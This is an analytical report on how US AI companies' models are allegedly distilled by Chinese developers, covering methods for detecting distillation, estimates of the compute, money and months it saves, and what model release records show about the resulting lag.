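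An earlier version of the suspect model can make its teacher easier to identify. A tester measures how much more probable each candidate's text is under the later version than under the earlier one. If the probability of Claude's text rose far more than that of GPT's, the model was probably trained on Claude's text after the earlier version. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect identification this way, and describes detection without an earlier version as quite difficult. But the earlier version has to predate the distillation. Jang and colleagues tried a similar method on their twelve models with mathematics prompts. It identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve when they supplied the original base model, but of only three when they supplied a version that had already learned from R1.

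Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, applied a classifier to the companies' own models. They collected passages of 90 to 220 words, such as news articles and product reviews, from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and adapted one open model separately to each family's writing. For a new text, they calculate

sₖ = average log pₖ − average log p₀

where pₖ is the probability that the version adapted to family k gives each token, and p₀ is the unadapted model's. They compare each sₖ with its usual value on text from unrelated models and assign the text to the family that stands out most.

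The classifier identified the right teacher for all six students whose teachers were known, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to that teacher. Among models with no declared teacher, MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo (93.8% of texts), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (85.2%) and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 (84.7%) most resembled Claude, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro (90.6%) most resembled GPT. These results match the accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well. xAI's Grok 4.7 also most resembled GPT, which fits Musk's partial admission.

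A share of 93.8% means that the classifier picked Claude over GPT and Gemini for nearly every MiniMax text. It doesn't mean that 93.8% of MiniMax's training data or ability came from Claude. The classifier has only those three options, so it would attribute text to one of them even if the model had learned from another Chinese model.

Ko and colleagues included a partial safeguard by counting the texts that none of the adapted versions predicted better than the unadapted model. These made up 68.2% of texts for Falcon3-7B and 74.6% for Granite-3.0-8B, which have no reported link to the three families, but at most 0.4% for the disputed models. That is decent evidence that the disputed models' training data contained a lot of text resembling GPT's or Claude's. However, Falcon and Granite are older and smaller, and a newer model may absorb more AI-written text from the web whether or not its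 developer wants it to. The classifier also identifies a family rather than a version, so it can't settle whether Kimi K3 learned from Fable. Release dates are more directly relevant to that dispute.

### Marks that a provider plants in advance

A provider can avoid some of this ambiguity by putting a secret pattern into its model's outputs before anyone collects them. One common watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at each step into "green" tokens and the rest, and makes the model favour green ones. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of n tokens with g green ones has the score

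z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The problem is to detect the weak preference for green tokens that a student may pick up from training on marked text. With γ at 0.25, a thousand tokens of unmarked text should contain about 250 green ones. If a suspect model produces 300, the z-score is 3.65, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) does so with a third, unmarked model. The method computes the direction in which training on the suspect's text would move that model's weights, and compares it with the direction for the marked teacher's text. The researchers tested it on 1,200 students distilled from a 14B model's mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of students when the watermark used a window of one token and 45% when it used a window of three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%.

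Sun and colleagues' PROSE method marks sentence structure instead of word choice. The researchers chose four secret structures for the last sentence of a school mathematics answer. One example is "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42", where the words can vary as long as the structure stays the same. They had a language model write solutions with these endings, then fine-tuned a 3B Qwen model on 500 of those solutions and 500 ordinary answers. The fine-tuned model then used a secret structure in 98 of 100 new mathematics answers and in none of 500 answers on other tests.

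To test a suspect, the owner sends it M new mathematics questions and counts the conclusions that match. The suspect fails if the count reaches

t = M·p₀ + √((M/2) · ln(1/α))

where p₀ is a cautious estimate of how often an unmarked model would match by chance, and α is the false-positive rate the owner will accept. Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 questions each, which puts p₀ at no more than 0.0295 with 95% confidence. For M = 100 and α = 0.001, t is 2.95 + 18.58, or 22 after rounding up.

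There were only three control models, and two of them are Qwen models. The threshold also depends on the subject. When Sun and colleagues repeated the work with medical questions, unmarked models matched 6 to 10 times in 100, because doctors' conclusions naturally take some of the chosen forms. At 10 matches, the same formula would give a threshold of about 35.

The researchers then trained students on 1,000 examples each, varying how many were mathematics questions for the marked teacher. The rest were general requests.

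| Mathematics questions in 1,000 examples | Matches in 100 test answers | Over the threshold of 22? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 50 | 57 | yes |
| 100 | 78 | yes |
| 200 | 82 | yes |
| 400 | 89 | yes |
| 600 | 92 | yes |
| 800 | 93 | yes |

Fifty questions were more than enough for detection. In the same tests, five earlier fingerprints failed at every dose. Several of them depend on secret questions with secret answers, and a company collecting mathematics data has no reason to ask those questions.

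Up to a point, the number of matches also indicates how many marked questions the student was trained on. The rise from 57 to 78 matches is too large to be chance, so an owner could distinguish training on 50 questions from training on 100. Above that, the number of matches rises too slowly to be as informative. With 100 test answers, 89 and 93 matches are statistically indistinguishable, although the second student saw twice as many mathematics questions. The experiment also varied the share and the number of marked questions together, so it doesn't show whether 50 marked answers would be detectable among a million others, which is closer to how a large developer would use them. The mark also covers only one subject, so a provider that marked only mathematics would learn nothing about a campaign for code.

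### Exposure and capability

Even a perfect detector of distillation would not show how much a rival gained, because a student model can pick up a clear trace of its teacher from data that contains nothing useful. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy became much fonder of owls, but the lists contained no coding or medicine for it to learn. This effect depends on a shared base model, which Kimi and Claude don't have, so it can't explain why Kimi calls itself Claude. In a more practical case, the imitation models of 2023 took on ChatGPT's manner but closed little of the gap in ability.

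R1's 32B student is an example of the reverse. Training on R1's outputs raised its AIME score by about 46 points, one of the largest documented gains from distillation, yet its similarity to R1 was 3.77, about what Llama scores against GPT-4o. Ranking models by similarity would have put it among the least distilled. A better test might well detect the distillation, because SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of the 1.5B and 7B students, which scored even lower on similarity. How easily distillation can be detected therefore depends on the test as well as the student.

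Traces of a teacher can also remain in a model after further training has reduced the share of its ability that came from the teacher. RL added 17 to 20 points to the AIME scores of two later versions of R1's 7B student, and R1's grammar remained detectable in models of this kind. If a company started its model on Claude's outputs and then spent a year on RL, a classifier might give the same result at the start and end of that year.

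Sun and colleagues had seven student models with known doses of a teacher's mathematics. They counted the marks in each student's answers but did not report how well the students solved the problems. Measuring both would show whether skill levels off at the same dose as the marks or keeps rising after the marks level off.

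## Converting a capability gain into compute, money and months

Even when researchers can measure a student's gain, the result is hard to interpret. A gain of eighteen points on a coding test has no obvious equivalent in money or months. One way to compare such gains is to estimate how much more computing power the developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the teacher. Researchers can then estimate the cost and time from the compute, though each conversion adds assumptions.

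### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out this method for any technique that improves a model after its main training. For distillation it has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C, without the teacher's data, and test it.
2. Add the teacher's data and test the model again.
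3. Estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the teacher's data would reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result, G, is the compute-equivalent gain.

For step 3, researchers plot the scores of several models that had no teacher's data against their training compute, draw a line through the points, and find where the line reaches the student's new score. A common simplification is that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, s. If the teacher's data add Δ points, then

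G = 10^(Δ/s)

The student in the first section's example rose from 40 to 58 on a coding test with the rival's data, and would have reached 52 with a free teacher's data. Suppose tenfold compute adds 20 points on this test. The rival's data then had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(18/20), or 7.9, and the free teacher's data would have had the same effect as multiplying it by 10^(12/20), or 4.0. The counterfactual gain from using the rival's data instead of the free teacher's, the developer's next best option, was therefore equivalent to doubling compute.

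These numbers depend heavily on the slope. If tenfold compute added only 10 points, the same 18-point rise would give a G of 63. On a test where extra compute hardly helps, G becomes enormous even if the student has learned little. Davidson and colleagues give the real example of a model that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. A straight-line estimate puts the gain at a factor of 5 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 on another. The researchers consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

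Davidson and colleagues also looked at a case of distillation. Orca, a 13B model, was fine-tuned on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using about 2.5% of its original training compute. It then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. They guess that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute, so G is about 10. But the compute used for ChatGPT is not public, and their guess is the midpoint of a range from 4 to 24. The two models also differ in design and training data, which adds error.

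G measured on a small student may not hold for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some training improvements help mainly at large scale, so progress can look unlimited when measured against one reference model and nonexistent against another. A G of 10 for a 13B model in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a student with trillions of parameters.

### Epoch's estimate

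In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students with other models by pretraining compute. The students needed several times less compute for their GPQA scores and multiple orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores. Epoch found the size of that difference suspicious.

The scores given earlier roughly reproduce this pattern. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a rule that *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* also uses. If two models train on equal amounts of text, their compute therefore differs by the ratio of their sizes. R1's 1.5B student scored 83.9% on MATH-500, nearly the same as the 84.0% of Alibaba's ordinary 32B model, so G is about 32/1.5, or 21. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest student to match the ordinary 32B model was the 7B one, so G is about 32/7, or 4.6.

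But the ordinary 32B model had never learned to reason at length, so DeepSeek's 32B model trained with RL alone is a better proxy for what a developer could do without a teacher. Its scores fall between those of two students, which gives a range for G.

| Test | G against the ordinary 32B model | G against the 32B model trained with RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | about 21 | 4.6 to 21 |
| GPQA Diamond | about 4.6 | 2.3 to 4.6 |

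The MATH row is probably still too high, because DeepSeek built its 1.5B and 7B students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Epoch says in a note that the students learned from R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek describes fine-tuning on generated examples, which is closer to what a campaign can do.

For evidence about models with broad abilities, Epoch then cites Olmo 3, which it says outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the developers used distillation along with many other methods, Epoch treats this sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

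Ettinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that their own model narrows the gap to Qwen3 32B. In their results, the later version, Olmo 3.1, beats Qwen3 32B on 7 of 16 benchmarks and loses on 9. It scores higher on AIME 2025 (78.1% to 70.9%) and lower on GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%), so the saving, whatever its exact size, varied by subject.

The sixfold figure isn't a reliable upper bound either. It would be one if Qwen3 had learned nothing from other models, but if Alibaba also trained it on synthetic data, both models had teachers and comparing them can't isolate the effect of having one. Qwen models were also among Olmo's teachers, so Olmo benefited from some of the training Alibaba had already paid for. The token count also leaves out the compute used to generate Olmo's synthetic data, which took more chip-hours than the training itself.

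Epoch's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, Epoch thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that rely heavily on recalled knowledge. OpenAI can use its teacher models' full output probabilities and hidden reasoning, so a rival without that access should expect to gain less from distillation.

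Epoch weakly guesses from these cases that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. That is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because none of the cases compares a broadly capable model trained with a teacher's data to the same model trained without it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a student can approach its teacher's benchmark scores without learning to recover from mistakes, in which case G would overstate how much general ability the data replaced.

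Another mismatch is that the tenfold gap is in total spending on computing, while G multiplies only the compute for training a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If distillation let MiniMax do its final runs with a third of the compute, MiniMax would save two thirds of 22.6%, or 15% of its R&D computing. To have the same effect as tripling the whole budget, the teacher's data would have to replace experiments as well.

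Denain and Wu considered whether learning from the leaders lets a company run fewer experiments, which would give final training runs a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. The timing also weakens distillation as an explanation, because MiniMax's spending figures end in September 2025 and the NSA, CISA and FBI date its distillation to late 2025. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

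### From compute to months

A compute-equivalent gain saves time because a developer's effective compute would have grown anyway. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If it grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^(m/12) in m months. Setting this equal to G gives

months = 12 × ln(G) / ln(g)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a value for each part of g. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved 2 to 6 times a year, so g is between 10 and 30. Epoch AI's November 2026 update also puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

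Algorithmic progress is much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of general capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, which would put g between 15 and 300. These estimates may count some of the gains from distillation twice, since training on a stronger model's outputs is one way developers have become more efficient.

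The months saved depend on the follower's own g, which may be lower than the leader's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A company whose total compute grows at that rate, and whose algorithms don't improve, would have a g of 2.5. The table gives the months saved.

| G | g = 2.5 | g = 5 (compute only) | g = 15 | g = 30 |
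|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

A threefold gain saves about 8 months if only compute grows, and about 5 if algorithms also improve threefold each year. The same gain saves a slower developer more time, so if export controls slow a company's growth in compute, each successful campaign saves it more months.

These are months of the follower's own progress. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader improves by 3 points a month and the follower by 1, the 6 points from the first section's example shrink the backward-looking gap by two months but save the follower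 six months of work. An official and a sceptic could therefore seem to disagree when they are quoting different measures of the same gain.

The formula is unreliable when something other than training compute limits progress. Suppose a company needs twelve months for its next model: six to build RL environments, three for experiments and three for the training run. Cutting training compute to a third shortens the run from three months to one. That saves two months, but the formula gives five to eight. If the rival's model also writes half of the environments, the company might save another three months. G would not include those three months, because the saving is in engineers' time.

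The conversion also breaks down near the top of a test's scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that on bounded measures, models with much less compute eventually approach the leaders' scores without any help, because the leaders run out of room to improve. A student model that makes up the last few points on such a test may appear to have saved years.

Distillation gives a follower a one-time gain. Data that advance it by eight months do not make it improve any faster afterwards, so it has to collect data again from each stronger teacher to keep the advantage.

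### What the answers cost, and what they replace

In the invented agent session from the section on the campaigns, the teacher read 480,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 over 20 exchanges. At assumed list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the session costs $2.40 + $0.25 = $2.65. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make 650,000 such sessions and cost about $1.7 million. If the provider charged a tenth of the price for text it had already processed, the total would fall to about $440,000.

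Suppose one session in five is good enough to keep, which leaves 130,000. The table compares ways of getting that many.

| Source of 130,000 usable sessions | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Rival's model at the assumed list prices | $1.7 million |
| The same, with repeated text at a tenth of the price | $0.44 million |
| Open model on rented chips | $0.13 million |
| Human experts at an assumed $100 per task | $13 million |

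The third row assumes a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 × 37 billion operations. At a tenth of an H100's peak speed, the job takes about 66,000 chip-hours, which costs about $132,000 at $2 an hour. It would cost more in practice, because long sessions are inefficient to process and developers generate a lot of text they never use.

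Compared with paying human experts, the campaign saves about $11 million, or 8% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year. Compared with using an open model, it costs more, so a company that already has a good open teacher would pay for Claude because it expects better data. A chip shortage could be another reason, since chips may be unavailable at any price. Interconnects observes that getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips, and that a company can pay for API access as it goes. But the open teacher needs only 66,000 chip-hours, under 5% of what Olmo 3 took to train, so even a company short of chips could probably spare them.

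The companies may also have paid less than list price. According to the agencies, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. But their costs also included resellers' margins, accounts lost to bans, and the engineers who ran the collection and cleaned the data.

The savings from avoiding failed experiments are the hardest to price and possibly the largest. A teacher model's answers reflect everything its developer tried, including what didn't work. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final training runs. A rival doesn't have to repeat all of that search, but the answers don't reveal how OpenAI got its model to produce them. If MiniMax could skip a tenth of its own spending outside final runs, it would save another $11 million, as much as it saves on human experts.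 Nobody has measured what fraction a rival can actually skip.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The training cost that the agencies call misleading is $5.576 million. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as H800 chip-hours converted into dollars at market rates, which at $2 an hour means about 2.8 million chip-hours. It covers the official training of V3, and DeepSeek said when it published the figure that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

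Adding the price of a teacher's answers would not change the published figure much unless there were a great many of them. At $25 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens (the size of the set DeepSeek used to train R1's students) would cost $100,000, or about 2% of that figure, and 100 billion would cost $2.5 million. The advisory's summary gives no amount for V3. The agencies may be using the data's "true cost" to mean part of what American companies spent developing the teachers, but DeepSeek would not have had to spend that sum to replace the data.

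The omitted experiments matter more. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D computing as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, V3's total R&D computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. So the agencies are right that $5.6 million badly understates the cost of developing V3, but distillation is probably not the main reason.

### Subtracting the next best teacher

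Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, compare a company that distils from the market leader with one that buys its training data elsewhere. Both models improve with the number of training tokens, n, according to

quality = q_max − k / n^t

where q_max is the best quality that this kind of training can reach, t (between 0 and 1) sets how fast the returns diminish, and k is larger for less useful data. To get the same quality from another source, a company needs more tokens by a factor of

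(k_other / k_rival)^(1/t)

If t is 0.3 and the data's k is 20% larger, the factor is 1.8. If each token of the alternative data also costs twice as much, the alternative is 3.7 times as expensive.

Sen and colleagues assume that outside data always cost at least as much as the leader's tokens and never produce better students. That is plausible for data from human experts, but an open model can be cheaper, and in the agent experiments four open teachers produced better students than GPT-5.3-Codex did. In such a case, the counterfactual gain from using the American model would be negative.

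A developer can also use its own models as a substitute, as the Xiaomi team's experiments with specialist teachers showed, except in fields where those models almost always fail.

The quality of the open substitute depends partly on whether the distillation campaigns continue. In October 2026, Epoch's *Data Insights* listed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model for cyber tasks, at a level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Any other company that lost access to Claude could use GLM-5.3 instead. But Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, and if that helped GLM-5.3, the substitute is itself partly a product of distilling Claude. Blocking one company might set it back only slightly, because the others would keep releasing open models that it could distill. Blocking all of them would set them back further, and the setback would grow as the existing open models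 became outdated.

### The follower's delay

A company that distills another model must wait for that teacher model to be released, collect its answers, train on them, and then test and release its own model. Collection can be fast, since Anthropic's count for DeepSeek's July campaign covers only 14 days. Post-training on the answers is also fairly quick. All of Olmo 3's post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages. Putting the teacher's text into pretraining instead requires a new run, and Epoch AI considers runs of up to about nine months economically sensible.

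Suppose the cycle takes d months from the teacher's release to the student's, and that each cycle recovers a share R of the follower's gap to the teacher. The leader keeps improving at a steady rate in the meantime. If the follower starts a cycle x months behind, it finishes

d + (1 − R)x

months behind. With d = 4 and R = 0.6, a company that starts 12 months behind is 8.8 months behind after one cycle and 7.5 after two. The lag settles at d/R, or 6.7 months. That is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, according to Epoch AI, but other plausible inputs would give quite different results. Even a perfect copier, with R = 1, stays four months behind, because it always learns from a model that is already out.

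If the company's own research adds the equivalent of *a* months of the leader's progress in each cycle, the lag settles instead at (*d* − *a*)/*R*, or 3.3 months when *a* = 2. The lag reaches zero only when *a* equals *d*, meaning that the company's own research advances as fast as the leader does. Copying the teacher's answers can bring the company close enough for a good idea of its own to put it ahead, but copying alone cannot close the gap.

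Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion with a continuous model in which ideas spread from leader to follower in proportion to the gap between them. In his illustrative case, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn as it gets closer. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan's model covers every way ideas spread, so the 81% is not an estimate for distillation.

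Public rankings offer a rough test of whether leaders' progress speeds up followers in this way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines whether a developer's next model improves more in categories where its rivals are stronger, after controlling for its previous model's score. The estimate is −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, which gives no sign that it does. The margin of error still allows a modest positive effect, and the analysis pools leaders with followers, so it can't rule out that distillation helps particular companies.

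### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Sen and colleagues assume that a model trained only on a teacher model's outputs can never surpass the teacher, because the outputs contain no information the teacher lacks. Lambert's counterexample is Claude Sonnet, which learned from the larger Opus and then outranked it for a time, probably around version 3.5.

The example is weaker than it looks, because Lambert thinks the teachers were unreleased versions of Opus. Sonnet may have beaten the released Opus without beating the version it learned from, and a rival has access only to the released one.

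A better reason to doubt a strict ceiling is that developers rarely train on everything the teacher writes. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem 20% of the time. In 16 independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer with a reliable test can keep a correct attempt and discard the rest, so its student learns from a correct solution to a problem the teacher usually gets wrong. The test adds information that the teacher's answers alone do not contain. Combining several teachers, or adding RL afterwards, can also make a student better than any of its teachers.

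This works best in mathematics and software, where programs can check the results. But the leader can filter its own model's attempts in the same way, and it can start with a stronger, unreleased model. A follower could still overtake a released model on skills it tests more carefully, or trains its model on more, than the leader does.

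## What the record of model releases shows

If a distillation campaign saves a company months of work, the models the company releases should score higher or come out sooner than they otherwise would have. The public record can be used to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, but estimating from the same record how much distillation has narrowed that gap is much harder.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

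Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks over several years, because the best models eventually answer nearly everything and developers move on to harder tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then looks for the values that best fit the known results under the formula

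expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, while one at 157 should score about 80% and one at 162 about 92%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, the best score to date has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The ECI scores below come from Epoch's September 2026 data unless stated otherwise.

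Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives 158 and 163. A five-point gap is 4.3 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 4.0 months at 15 points a year. But each score has a 90% interval about 5 or 6 points wide. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points, or roughly 1 to 8 months.

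### How many months behind?

Converting a gap in points into months is one way to state a lag, and scaling01 describes three others. The first is the time since the leaders released a model just above the follower's level, which understates the lag, and the second is the time since they released one just below it, which overstates the lag. The third is the time since a line drawn through the leaders' scores passed the follower's level. The table gives all three measures for four Chinese models, each the best in China when it was released.

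| Model | Released | ECI | Months since US model above | Months since US model below | Months by trend line | Points behind US leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

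The choice of method matters most for R1, which arrived just after a large American advance. The gap in points and the gap in time can also move in opposite directions. Qwen3.7-Max trailed by twice as many points as Kimi K2 Thinking, but was no further behind in time on two of the three measures.

Published lags differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, also for Epoch, find that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in their October 2025 analysis. The open models trailed by 8 points on average, which would be seven months at 14 points a year.

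The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one of two government bodies that run their own tests, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names US models of similar ability rather than giving a gap in months. GLM-5.2 is similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

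The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. According to its July result, quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks that take many steps to break into.

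### Why a lag does not identify its cause

SCSP wants stronger protection against distillation, but it concedes that "Convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from distilled gains. It reads an Epoch chart as showing that the US lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe campaigns going back to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the campaigns they describe, and the lead widened while those campaigns were under way. The gap also depends on how fast American developers improve, and they were improving faster in 2025, so a change in the gap in either direction doesn't show what distillation contributed.

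A steady lag is just as hard to interpret. If Chinese models trail by seven months, they might have trailed by seven or by twelve without distillation, and nobody can observe which. At least four factors besides distillation affect the lag.

Compute is the most important factor. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap has stayed fairly constant because the overall compute gap has too. It is also uncertain how much compute Chinese companies have. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports a senior US official's claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and says other developers used clusters in Southeast Asia. An outsider who underestimates a company's compute will attribute too much of its progress to other causes.

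Published methods let followers catch up without copying any outputs. Epoch points out that several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Knowing that an approach works can be enough to make a rival put serious effort into it. A lag of several months could therefore occur without any distillation.

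Talent and benchmark tuning also affect how far a rival appears to lag. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis credits the research of Moonshot's roughly 300 employees with making up for much of the company's shortage of compute. Tuning a model for benchmarks makes its lag look shorter than it is. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models translate a program into another language.

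### Whether Claude Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3

Release dates are more useful for checking specific accusations, such as the agencies' claim that Fable 5 data helped to train Kimi K3. Lambert doubts this claim because of the timing. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and K3 came out on 16 July, when Fortune (2026) covered its launch. Moonshot would have had 37 days to collect Fable's answers, train on them, and test and release the result.

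That is enough for a late round of supervised fine-tuning. At the pace of DeepSeek's 14-day collection and Olmo 3's nine days of post-training, Moonshot would have had two weeks left for testing. But K3 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as Olmo 3's 32B model, and developers usually follow fine-tuning with a long period of RL. Fable almost certainly came too late for K3's pretraining on trillions of tokens. (Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when Clark wrote on 20 July, so it could have gone on adjusting the version that people later downloaded.)

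K3's score can also be explained without a contribution from Fable. A straight line from R1 to Qwen3.7-Max, extended to July, predicts a score of about 155.2 for the best Chinese model. K3 scored 2.1 points higher, but its 90% interval, 154.7 to 159.7, includes the prediction. The newsletter writer Zvi also notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Distillation from older models may have helped produce that trend, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of campaigns in general. But a large, sudden boost from Fable would probably have put K3 well above the line.

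K3's improvement also had other causes. The model has nearly three times as many parameters as K2. Moonshot says K3's design turns compute and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's, according to *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* in The Indian Express. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone.

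The agencies and Lambert could both be right if Moonshot collected a lot of Fable data but got little from it in time for K3. Anthropic's logs could narrow the dispute, because answers collected in mid-June had a chance of reaching K3, while those collected in mid-July had almost none. Lambert makes the same argument about GLM-5.2, and it is stronger there because that model came out only a week after Fable.

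### The teachers listed for R1 and V3

GPT-5 is one of twelve American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when R1 and V3 first came out, but DeepSeek revised both models several times. The table shows when each listed model first became available for training a DeepSeek release.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Listed teachers that had come out since the previous row |
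|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | none |
| V3, March version | 24 Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, May version | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The list also has "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI's names for any model. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.)

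Later revisions can therefore account for every teacher, but not all within the period the agencies give, because Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Some teachers also came out only shortly before the models they would have helped train. Sonnet 4 preceded the May version of R1 by six days, and GPT-5 preceded V3.1 by two weeks. The most likely explanation is that the agencies used the names R1 and V3 for a whole series of models, some released after mid-2025, and combined the teachers for all of them.

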